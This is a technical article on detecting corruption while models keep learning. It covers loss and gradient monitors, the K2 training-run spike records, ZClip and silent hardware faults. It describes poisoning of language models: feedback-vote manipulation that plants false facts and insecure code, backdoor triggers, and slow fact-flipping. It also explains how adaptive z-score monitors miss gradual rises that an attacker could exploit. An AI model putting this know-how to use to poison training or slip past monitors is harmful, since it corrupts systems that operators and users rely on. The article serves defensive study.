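# Detecting corruption during online learning from loss, gradients and weights

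## What can be monitored while a model keeps learning

In online learning, a model keeps changing as data arrive, usually seeing each item only once. This suits problems where a model soon becomes outdated, such as spam filtering, price prediction and recommendation. But for as long as learning continues, a run of bad data, a hostile user's votes or a faulty processor can damage the model while it stays in use. Corruption is any unwanted change that reaches a model through its training process, whether or not anyone intended it.

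Operators who notice corruption in time can stop training and return to a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model. To notice it, they need a measurement that changes when the damage begins. The loss, the size of the gradient, and the size of the weights or of their change all require little or no extra computation during training. How much these measurements reveal depends heavily on the kind of corruption, and for some kinds they reveal very little.

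### The online update

A trained model stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers, its weights, written θ. At step t the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts those examples badly. It then computes the gradient g(t), the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

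θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t)

The learning rate η scales the step. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) applies this rule to a two-class classifier that learns from one example per step, with an added term that keeps the weights small. The order of the examples matters in online learning, unlike in offline training, where the final weights are those that minimise the loss on a fixed dataset. Changing one example changes every later set of weights, and the same bad example can do more harm at some points in the stream than at others. When the learning rate shrank quickly, for instance, the most damaging positions were near the start, where the steps were still large.

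Wang and Chaudhuri also separate two uses of an online learner. In the semi-online setting, people use only the classifier produced at the end of the stream. In the fully-online setting, they rely on every intermediate version, as with a tool that predicts stock prices. A late alarm in a semi-online run may waste only computing time, provided it comes before release. In a fully-online run, people have already acted on the damaged model's output by the time a late alarm comes.

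A developer who trains once on a fixed dataset can inspect the data beforehand, shuffle them, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Continual learning, which means training on a sequence of tasks or data distributions while trying to keep earlier abilities, gives the developer less of this control. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes its standing problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on earlier tasks can drop sharply after updates on later ones. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes this as a tension between stability, the ability to retain performance on old tasks, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data.

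Forgetting damages a model even when none of the data is bad, and the training loss may not reflect it, because the current batches may contain only the new task. A rise in the loss between tasks is also poor evidence of trouble, since the new task may simply be harder. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* measures plasticity on a separate probing task, because scores taken along the training sequence are comparable only if the tasks are equally difficult.

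Some commercial models already update so often that there is little time to inspect each version. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor says most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a model every few months. For its coding model Composer, Cursor reports a new checkpoint every five hours, which leaves enough time for automated tests but not for much human review.

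### Where corruption gets in

Bad data is the most familiar cause of corruption. When someone introduces it on purpose, security researchers call it poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage. It cites a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms as the first known example. In another early attack, researchers fed a spam filter "spam" messages full of long word sequences from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail too.

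An attacker who controls the labels can also attach wrong ones, which is called label flipping. Without that control, an attacker can still choose the examples that someone else labels, as when a malware author submits files to a threat-intelligence platform that labels them with antivirus signatures.

An attacker needs even less access to corrupt a model through user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user can change a language model for everybody using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The model's answers vary at random, so suitable prompts sometimes produce the answer the attacker wants, which the attacker then upvotes. Training on such votes added invented facts and false financial news to the model and made it more likely to write insecure code. Each vote was a permitted use of the interface, so a filter that looks for rule-breaking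 would not detect the attack.

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send their weight changes to a central server, which combines them. A malicious participant can send a harmful update without training on any data. The remaining source of corruption is hardware, where a defective processor may return a wrong number without raising an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Bad data, labels and feedback all act through g(t). A contributed update replaces all or part of g(t), and a hardware fault can change g(t) or overwrite part of θ.

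### Loss, gradient norm and weights

The batch loss is the average loss over the examples in one batch. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one example is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the label in the data. A loss spike is a sharp, short rise above the recent level. Batch losses fluctuate and drift downwards even in healthy training, so monitors usually compare each value with a recent window, for example using a robust z-score, which is the distance from the recent median divided by the typical spread.

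The gradient norm ‖g(t)‖ is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how strongly a batch pushes on the weights, but not in which direction. Many training programs limit the norm with gradient clipping, which replaces g with g·min(1, C/‖g‖). This shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and keeps its direction. A monitor should record the norm before clipping, because afterwards every gradient that was longer than C has length C.

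The weight norm ‖θ(t)‖ is a check on the overall magnitude of the weights, and a blunt one. If the weights have length 100 and an update of length 1 arrives at a right angle to them, the new length is 100.005. The weight change ‖θ(t) − θ(s)‖ between two moments s and t is more sensitive. Over a single step of the rule above it equals η·‖g(t)‖ and adds nothing to the gradient norm, but over many steps it shows whether the updates accumulate or cancel. Ten thousand steps of length 0.001 in one direction carry the weights a distance of 10, while the same steps in random directions carry them about 0.1. (The full difference, with its direction, is a task vector when s and t are the start and end of training on a task.)

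### A worked example

Logistic regression computes the weighted sum θ·x of an input vector x, where θ is the vector of weights, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)) that the label y is 1 rather than 0. The loss is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. In both cases, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum is p − y, and the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the weights is x. The gradient of the loss for one example is therefore (p − y)·x, and its norm is |p − y|·‖x‖.

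The inputs in this example have length 2. The first two rows below use the same input, and the model gives its true label a probability of 0.95. The last row uses a different input, for which the model already favors the wrong label.

| Label in the data | Probability under the model | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Flipped | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| False, but already favoured by the model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.8 |

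The flipped label stands out, with nearly sixty times the loss of the true one and nineteen times the gradient norm. The false label in the last row has a much lower loss and gradient norm. The model gives the correct label for that same input a probability of only 0.4, which produces a loss of 0.92 and a norm of 1.2, so a monitor would rate the correct label as more suspicious than the false one. Loss and gradient norm measure disagreement with the current model, so they track false labels only where the model is already right.

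Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples in image classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. In one test they laid images of coats over images of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these to the training set. The poisoned examples produced larger gradients that pointed against the clean ones. The gap was wider when the researchers retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because clean examples produced small gradients by then. In another test they stamped a white square on 1% of the images and labelled them "coat". The gradients of these images stood out early in retraining, but the difference shrank as the network learned the square.

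Hong and colleagues knew which examples they had poisoned, but an operator doesn't and usually has only the batch average to look at, which dilutes the evidence. If each of the 100 examples in a batch has a loss of 0.051, flipping one label raises the mean loss to just 0.081. The gradient norm of the batch can even fall. If all 100 inputs are identical, the flipped example's gradient points in the opposite direction to the other 99 and partly cancels them, so the norm drops from 0.1 to 0.08. If the inputs are all at right angles to one another, the norm instead doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

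Clipping each example's gradient before averaging limits the effect of a surprising example. A limit of 1.0 would reduce the flipped label's push from 1.9 to 1.0 but would not change the push from the false label in the last row. In one test by Hong and colleagues, random label flipping with 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones lowered a classifier's accuracy by 2.8%, and a clipping limit of 4.0 reduced that drop to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack, limits between 4 and 8 did not help, and a limit of 2.0 increased the drop from 17.8% without clipping to 21.7%.

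### False alarms and delay

Any alarm needs a threshold, and statisticians have long studied how the threshold affects false alarms and detection delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define the false alarm rate as one divided by the average run length, which is the mean number of observations (here, updates) before a detector goes off when nothing has changed. A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 means about a hundred false alarms over 100,000 updates. The detection delay is the number of updates between the start of a change and the alarm.

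Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with noisy measurements that have a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the measurements moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. In one simulated run, a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

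Smaller changes take disproportionately longer to detect. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly |log α|/D, where α is the false alarm rate and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the data's distribution differs after the change. For a shift of m standard deviations in the mean of normally distributed data, D is m²/2. At one false alarm per 1,000 observations, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 14 observations to detect, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,400. If ordinary batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and one flipped label in every batch raises the loss by 0.03, the shift is 0.3 standard deviations and takes about 150 batches to detect. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

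It also assumes that healthy data keep looking the same. Most long-running streams, however, have some concept drift, which is a legitimate change over time in the data or in the relation that the model should learn. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, from real drift, in which the link between inputs and labels changes. Drift may be sudden, pass through intermediate stages, or alternate between old and new data with the new becoming more frequent. In the logistic example, a sudden real drift might make the opposite label correct. Until the model adapted, every correctly labelled example would have a loss of 3.0 and a gradient norm of 1.9, the same as a flipped label.

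Korycki and Krawczyk argue that standard drift detectors do not solve this problem, because they test how far new data differ from old data without analysing the content. An attacker can inject a coherent false pattern when there is no real drift and make the learner adapt needlessly, or send contradictory examples during a real drift and slow the adaptation down. A learner that rejects everything unfamiliar cannot follow real change. NIST notes that industrial plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on live data to keep up with sensor drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector ignore a later attack.

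*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) formalizes the problem of detecting a critical change when a nuisance change, which the detector should ignore, may also occur. Its example is a machine bearing with an accelerometer attached. The readings change when the machine goes from idle to active (the nuisance change) and when the bearing fails (the critical change), so there are two healthy distributions, idle and active, and two faulty ones. Since nobody knows when the nuisance change will come, Lau and Tay judge a detector by its worst-case false alarms and detection delay over all possible times of that change. Their test uses a window of recent observations, and the required window length grows as 1/I, where I is the smallest divergence between any faulty distribution and any healthy one. If healthy data after a drift closely resemble corrupted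 data from before it, I approaches zero and no practical window is long enough. The method also requires a model of all four distributions, which an engineer can build by recording a bearing in each state. This is harder for the operator of a language model, who rarely knows what next month's legitimate data will look like.

### What kind of damage

Damage to overall accuracy is the easiest kind to detect. NIST calls it availability poisoning when it is deliberate, and notes that standard metrics such as accuracy and recall usually reveal it because the degradation is large. But by the time these metrics drop, the bad updates are already in the model.

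A backdoor is a behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017, BadNets, the first such attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary images can stay high, so a test without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor. The loss and gradient may reveal it, but mainly while the model is still learning the trigger, as in the white-square experiment of Hong and colleagues.

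Slow semantic manipulation is a gradual change in what a model asserts, prefers or does, made of steps that each look ordinary. For an example in the logistic model, suppose every batch of 100 contains one copy of the same false label, with a starting probability of 0.05, and 99 clean examples whose inputs are at right angles to it, and η is 0.01. The first copy raises the batch loss by 0.03, and each update slightly lowers the loss on the next copy. The false label's probability passes 0.5 after just under 10,000 updates and reaches 0.6 after about 12,000, when the extra batch loss is below 0.005. The false label moves the weights by at most 0.0002 per update, but by 1.7 in total. In an otherwise steady stream, a test against a fixed baseline could catch the early rise in the loss. A monitor that keeps re-estimating the normal level from recent batches to follow drift will absorb the rise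 into that level.

Language models can lose specific facts this way. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 items, some of which stated plausible falsehoods, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. At each checkpoint they computed log p(true answer) − log p(false answer) for the same questions, where a negative value marked a flipped fact. The models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases when 10% of the texts contained falsehoods, in 27–33% when half did, and in more than 55% when at least 90% did. These are high concentrations of falsehoods, because the training texts covered only these items.

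Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell severely at every dose of falsehoods but only modestly after the same training without them. The description of overall performance as intact in the paper's abstract is therefore too generous. Scores on two other benchmarks, for truthfulness and alignment, stayed largely stable, so whether a general test would have revealed the damage depended on which one the operator ran. Preferences changed little for long periods and then flipped abruptly. When all the texts contained falsehoods, a visible shift came after only about 1,000 updates.

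## The loss monitor of a 375-billion-parameter training run

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, a long run in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The text arrives as a stream, but nobody uses the model until the run ends, so pre-training is semi-online in Wang and Chaudhuri's terms.

The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi publishes unusually complete records of its training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters (weights) and uses 23 billion of them for each token. That model trained for 210,000 steps on one mixture of data and then 240,000 steps on another. An earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), covers a single model with 70 billion parameters. These runs had instabilities but no known attacks, so their logs give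 a background rate for how often the loss becomes unstable by itself and how many false alarms a poisoning detector based on the loss would raise.

### An alarm with fixed thresholds

The K2 Team's live monitor for the 70-billion-parameter model checks a short window of recent losses and raises an alarm only if the smallest exceeds one threshold and the largest exceeds a higher one. A single normal loss in the window prevents the alarm, so brief noise does not trigger it. The higher threshold prevents alarms when the loss settles on a slightly raised plateau. The engineers wanted both conditions because every restart uses computing time. According to *K2-V2*, narrow spikes often correct themselves, but wide ones sometimes lowered the model's scores on later tests.

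The monitor for the 375-billion-parameter model runs every 30 minutes and checks the loss of every step in the last 35 minutes. If ten consecutive steps all have a loss above 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2, the system restarts the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps. The run saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a spike that starts at step 1,130 sends it back to step 1,000. A looser test, with five steps above 0.95 and the largest above 0.99, only notifies the engineers.

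### A detector for use in hindsight

Fixed thresholds cannot compare runs whose losses sit at different levels. For that purpose the K2 Team scored every logged loss afterwards with a robust z-score:

z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 · MAD(t))

Here y(t) is the loss at step t, and m(t) is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. MAD(t), the median absolute deviation, is the median of |y(s) − m(s)| over the steps s in that window. For normally distributed noise, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, but a few extreme losses in the window barely change the MAD. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

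*K2-Horizon* reports a jump in the loss from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation. One unit of z was therefore about 0.18/15 = 0.012, and a loss counted as a spike from roughly 0.06 above the baseline. On the same scale, the live restart test requires ten losses in a row about 7 units above the baseline, one of them 26 units above it. The jump was far too short to set off the live monitor, and training continued unaffected.

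Even at a resolution of 0.012, a lot of bad text can pass unnoticed, because one batch for this model holds 33.6 million tokens. If poisoned tokens had a loss 5 higher than the tokens they replaced, they would have to make up 1.2% of the batch to raise its loss by 0.06. That is about 400,000 tokens, or several novels, in a single step. Fluent falsehoods of the kind that Churina and colleagues used raise the loss much less per token, so even more of them would fit under the threshold.

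### How often healthy training raises the alarm

When a run resumes from a checkpoint, the steps previously taken after that checkpoint are erased from its history. The K2 Team counted spikes both on these erased branches and on the accepted trajectory, which led to the final model. Here, a rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

| Run | Steps | Accepted spike episodes | Erased spike episodes | Rollbacks |
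|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The accepted trajectory of the 375-billion-parameter model contains 154 episodes, or about one every 2,900 steps. If the noise were normally distributed, z would exceed 5 by chance only once in 3.5 million steps. An alarm threshold based on the normal distribution would therefore produce far more false alarms than expected. Most episodes were short but had high peaks. In phase 1, half lasted four steps or fewer, and the median episode peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

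Of the 40 rollbacks in this model's pre-training, 35 followed a spike episode, and the longest rewound 4,217 steps. In one wide excursion that began at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above the baseline when the branch ended 433 steps after the onset. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same stretch without trouble.

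The rate of false alarms also depends on the learning rate. In the 70-billion run, the learning rate fell gradually from the start, and most spikes came in the first 40% of training. In five of the six newer models, the learning rate stayed at its peak throughout pre-training, and only 43–67% of spikes came that early. In the sixth, the 0.9-billion model, the learning rate fell, and 91% of spikes came early. The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate explains the late spikes. A model that must keep learning from new data cannot let its learning rate fall towards zero, so its operator should expect spikes for as long as it runs.

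### Ordinary causes of spikes

The table contains some evidence that a spike is not mainly caused by the batch just before it. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models received the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, yet the smaller one had 225 accepted spike episodes and the larger one 30. If bad batches were the main cause, the counts should have been much closer.

The most persistent failure of the 375-billion run came in phase 1. At around step 199,555 the loss jumped to about 18, twenty times its normal level, and training restarted from the checkpoint saved at step 199,500. Six of ten such attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked again within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the new attempt got past the point where the loss had spiked. Further spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The run resumed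 more than forty times from step 200,500 and got past these spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000.

If the attempt from step 196,000 met the same batches, a bad batch alone cannot explain why the failure recurred at one step. The weights and the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, must have contributed too. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experience with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Its developers saw more than 20 spikes, and replaying the batch that had preceded a spike did not reliably cause another. The K2 Team deliberately set no limit on how often the live monitor can return to the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step are a sign to engineers that the checkpoint itself needs attention.

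The optimizer can cause a spike because it keeps a memory of past gradients. The common optimizer Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of v, a running average of that weight's squared gradients:

v(t) = β₂·v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g(t)²

With β₂ at 0.999, the average v reaches back about a thousand steps. After a period of small gradients, v becomes small, and a gradient of ordinary size can then produce an oversized step. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) documents this in a language model that had seven spikes. Before each spike, v for some groups of weights shrank by about 0.1% per step, the rate at which it decays when new gradients add almost nothing. In a larger test, with a 187-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, a lower β₂ made spikes less frequent. Lowering β₂ does not eliminate spikes, however, since the K2 Team used 0.95 and still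 had hundreds.

Rounding alone can also cause a loss spike. In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) induced spikes by computing one normalization step at lower numerical precision. They also made a spike disappear just by stopping and resuming the run with the same data and random seed. Part of their software adds numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences were enough to avoid the spike. Their list of common causes also includes malformed text and hardware faults. All of these causes lead to abnormally large gradients, so one can't tell them apart from the loss or the gradient norm.

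Some ordinary faults produce a lasting rise in loss instead of a spike. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered efficient for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to climb and never recovered.

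The fault lay in the model's last layer, which gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Adam lets the average logit drift. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but computers store large numbers less precisely, so after enough drift the rounding error exceeds the differences between logits. When Chen and colleagues computed the last layer at higher precision, their runs stayed stable. The logits still grew, however, so monitoring logit size alone would have given a false alarm in these healthy runs.

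### The gradient norm and the weight norm

An early warning of a spike would let an operator intervene before the damage. The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm provides one by modeling the chance that a spike begins at each step, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how many spikes had just occurred. Only gradient norms from the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Norms from 11 to 100 steps before the spike added no measurable predictive power.

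The ten-step signal is too weak to act on. Phase 1 had about one accepted spike per 2,500 steps. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds by 1.9² = 3.6, but the chance of a spike beginning at the next step would still be only about one in 700. *K2-Horizon* also cautions that the rise in gradient norm comes so late that it may already be part of the spike. Under the Adam mechanism, gradient norms in some layers fall before a spike, and an alarm for high norms would miss those falls.

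Over longer periods, the gradient and weight norms change considerably even in healthy training. In the 70-billion-parameter run, the gradient norm started low, drifted upwards until about the middle of training and then declined. *K2-V2* notes that this decline is unusual, because gradient norms normally grow towards the end. The weight norm rose until about step 200,000 of 1.25 million and then drifted downwards. A fixed limit on either norm would have been stricter at some stages of the run than at others, and an alarm for any lasting trend would have gone off without cause.

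The weight norm flattened out once the learning rate had fallen below 1% of its peak. The K2 Team took this as a sign that the model might have stopped learning, and changed the schedule to hold the learning rate at 1% of its peak until the end of pre-training.

### A steady rise barely moves the z-score

The robust z-score detects sudden jumps in the loss well, but a slow rise hardly affects it. *K2-Horizon* does not discuss this weakness, but it follows from the formula, as the calculation below shows.

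Suppose that the loss rises by b at every step, without noise, and that the window covers W steps. The median of a steadily rising series is its middle value, which is the loss from half a window ago. The current loss is therefore always bW/2 above the median. After two windows, every |y(s) − m(s)| in the window also equals bW/2, and so does their median, the MAD. The score becomes

z = (bW/2) / (1.4826 · bW/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

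The slope b cancels out, so a loss that climbs ten times as fast has the same score, far below the threshold of 5. Noise lowers the average score further because it makes the MAD larger than bW/2.

A steep rise can still trigger the detector at the beginning, while the MAD reflects only the old noise. But one unit of z corresponds to a loss difference of 0.012, so the average z can reach 5 only if bW/2 exceeds 0.06, a rise of more than 0.12 per window. A window of 1% of phase 1 is 2,100 steps. If the loss rose by 0.024 per window from a baseline of 0.89, the average z would never exceed 1, however long the rise continued.

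The live monitor would eventually catch this rise, because its thresholds are fixed. The alert test would respond by the time the average loss passed 0.99, about 8,800 steps after the rise began. The restart test could take until the average passed 1.2, after about 27,000 steps. The system would then automatically go back at most 250 steps from the first flagged step, to a checkpoint that already contained nearly all of the damage. Engineers would have to work out when the rise began and restore one of the older checkpoints, which the K2 Team usually keeps at intervals of 5,000 steps.

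The z-score also falls back after a sudden, lasting jump in the loss. If the loss rose from 0.89 to 0.99 and stayed there, z would start at about 8. After half a window, most of the losses in the window would be at the new level, so the median would rise to that level too. The episode would then end even though the loss had not recovered. An attacker can exploit a baseline that follows the data, for example by raising the values gradually.

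When the K2 Team used the score, it partly avoided the problem by comparing the erased branches with the median and MAD of the accepted trajectory. A rising loss on a bad branch therefore could not raise its own baseline. This baseline is fixed, but it is available only after the engineers have decided which branch to keep.

### When the data change

Fixed thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they can raise false alarms when the training setup changes. Between the two phases of the 375-billion-parameter run, the K2 Team replaced the data mixture, reset the optimizer's state and raised the learning rate again from near zero. The average loss rose from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, even though nothing was wrong.

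With the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, the alert test would have gone off at every reading. The restart test would also have lost its protection against brief noise, because nearly every loss now exceeded 0.97 and a single step above 1.2 could have triggered a rollback. Waiting for the loss to return to the old range would not have helped, since it still averaged 0.98 over the final 1,000 steps. In the training stages that followed, the K2 Team used longer documents and more carefully selected data, and the loss fell to 0.41. At that level, the old restart test would not have caught a spike unless the loss at least doubled.

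*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that engineers must retune the thresholds whenever the range of the loss shifts. This is manageable when the change of data is planned, but in online learning, concept drift can happen without warning. An operator who sees the loss move from 0.88 to 1.10 then has to decide whether to raise the threshold or stop the run. At the same shift, a z-score would have jumped to about 18 and then adapted within roughly half a window without anyone having to decide, but it would adapt just as readily to corruption.

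### Clipping, skipping and retrying

Restarting a large run is expensive, so other developers try to stop a bad update before it reaches the weights. The K2 Team clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1.0, which affected about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. Kumar and colleagues argue that a fixed limit becomes too loose as training proceeds. If the typical gradient norm falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a gradient with a norm of 0.9 still passes unclipped, although it is now 4.5 times the typical norm.

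Their method, ZClip, adjusts the limit continuously. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the gradient norm, and gives each new norm a weight of 3%. If a gradient's norm lies z standard deviations above the mean and z exceeds 2.5, ZClip shortens the gradient to length

μ + (2.5²/z)·σ

The more extreme the gradient, the closer ZClip brings its norm to the mean. With a mean μ of 0.2 and an assumed standard deviation σ of 0.05, the gradient with norm 0.9 has a z of 14, and ZClip shortens it to about 0.22. ZClip then updates its running estimates with the shortened norm, so that one spike cannot inflate the limit for later gradients.

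Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip on a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of text. Training had 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit of 1.0 and none with ZClip. The model scored 49.3% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, with ZClip and 43.0% with the fixed limit. ZClip also kept training stable at three times the learning rate, while fixed clipping failed. At five times the rate, both methods failed. The gradient norm stayed high, so nearly every update needed clipping, and the loss still diverged.

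Like the robust z-score, ZClip can miss corruption that raises the gradient norm steadily, because its estimates mostly reflect the last few dozen steps. If the norm rises steadily without noise, a calculation like the one above gives a z that settles at about 1, whatever the slope. Clipping also hides evidence, since a spike that it prevents never appears in the loss. An operator who logs the unclipped norm should therefore also log its z each time ZClip clips the gradient.

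Ant Group's Ling Team trained a 290-billion-parameter model with a system that skips the update when it detects a loss spike and mixes the skipped data at random into later batches (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate for that step. The team had seen wide spikes push some test scores close to random guessing. It reports that skipping and retrying reduced the harm and allowed test scores to improve consistently during training.

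Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that skipping batches alone is a weaker remedy. When they skipped the batches that set off fast spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, new spikes followed later. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. Their models were small and deliberately unstable, so the results may not carry over to the Ling run, which also lowered its learning rate.

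Retrying makes sense when a spike comes from an unlucky combination of good data and a fragile model. If the data are poisoned, the model may train on them the second time, because in a different batch they may not raise the loss enough to be skipped again. The retries could help an operator tell these cases apart. Each example returns in a random later batch, so one that repeatedly coincides with spikes deserves inspection, while one that returns without a spike was probably not the main cause of the first.

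### Falling test scores without a spike

All of these methods depend on a visible disturbance in the loss or the gradient. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had a large temporary setback that showed up in neither its loss nor any loss-based alarm. The K2 Team tested the model at intervals on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Its scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and about 15 on GSM8K at step 20,000 of the first stage after pre-training. *K2-Horizon* reports no corresponding loss spike. By the next test, both scores had risen above their earlier levels.

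The loss curve published with these scores shows the loss only at the tested checkpoints, so a brief spike between two tests would not appear in it. The 375-billion-parameter model had similar but smaller falls on reasoning and programming tests in its last training stage, again without a noticeable change in the loss. The cause is unknown. The model may have briefly stopped answering in the format the tests require, which would lower its scores even if it had forgotten nothing.

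Whatever the cause, the training loss is an average over millions of tokens of mostly ordinary text, so it can stay the same while a model becomes much worse at answering questions. An online system that released every checkpoint would have given users the weaker model, and the loss monitor would not have flagged it. The test scores did show the drop, but an operator who relied on them would have needed a second test to find out that it was temporary.

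## Hardware faults during language-model training

Most broken hardware is easy to notice because the program crashes or the machine reports an error. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong number and training continues with it. GPUs, the processors that train most language models, protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits that let the hardware correct a flipped bit. These codes do not cover arithmetic, which a circuit may get wrong because of a manufacturing defect, ageing or, more rarely, radiation.

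Silent data corruption is unlikely on any one GPU, but large runs use thousands of GPUs for months. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites disruptions every one to two weeks for Google's Gemini models and six in 54 days for Meta's Llama 3. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such faults caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days, and a system that keeps learning on 100 GPUs would have one about every two years.

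Testing the hardware once, before training, is not enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked confirmed cases at the same company. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

### Injected faults and a fault-free twin

Real faults are hard to find and control, so Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults deliberately. They trained LLaMA-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications, which take up much of the computing time in language models. Their software restored the original bits after each faulty instruction, so the error remained only in the result. Each faulty run was paired with a fault-free run that used the same random seed and the same batches in the same order. Two fault-free runs ended with exactly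 the same weights, so any difference between the paired runs came from the fault.

Only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. The models computed in bfloat16, which uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its remaining digits. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0, turning bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), which is 256 for bit 3 and about 10¹⁹ for bit 6.

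Where the fault occurred mattered as much. In the forward pass, the model computes its predictions and the loss, and in the backward pass, the training program computes the gradient. The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model. Attention logits are the scores that determine how strongly the other tokens influence each token's representation.

| Place of the fault | Loss | Gradient norm before clipping | Largest attention logit | Weights compared with the twin |
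|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Normal | About 2 | Changes smoothly | Identical |
| Forward pass, attention scores | Close to normal | About 2 | 3,000 to 3 × 10²⁰ for some bits | Different |
| Forward pass, elsewhere | Close to normal, with a few small spikes | About 2 | Normal | Different |
| Backward pass | Clearly higher for some bits | 10² to 10¹⁹, or infinite, for some bits | Normal | Different |

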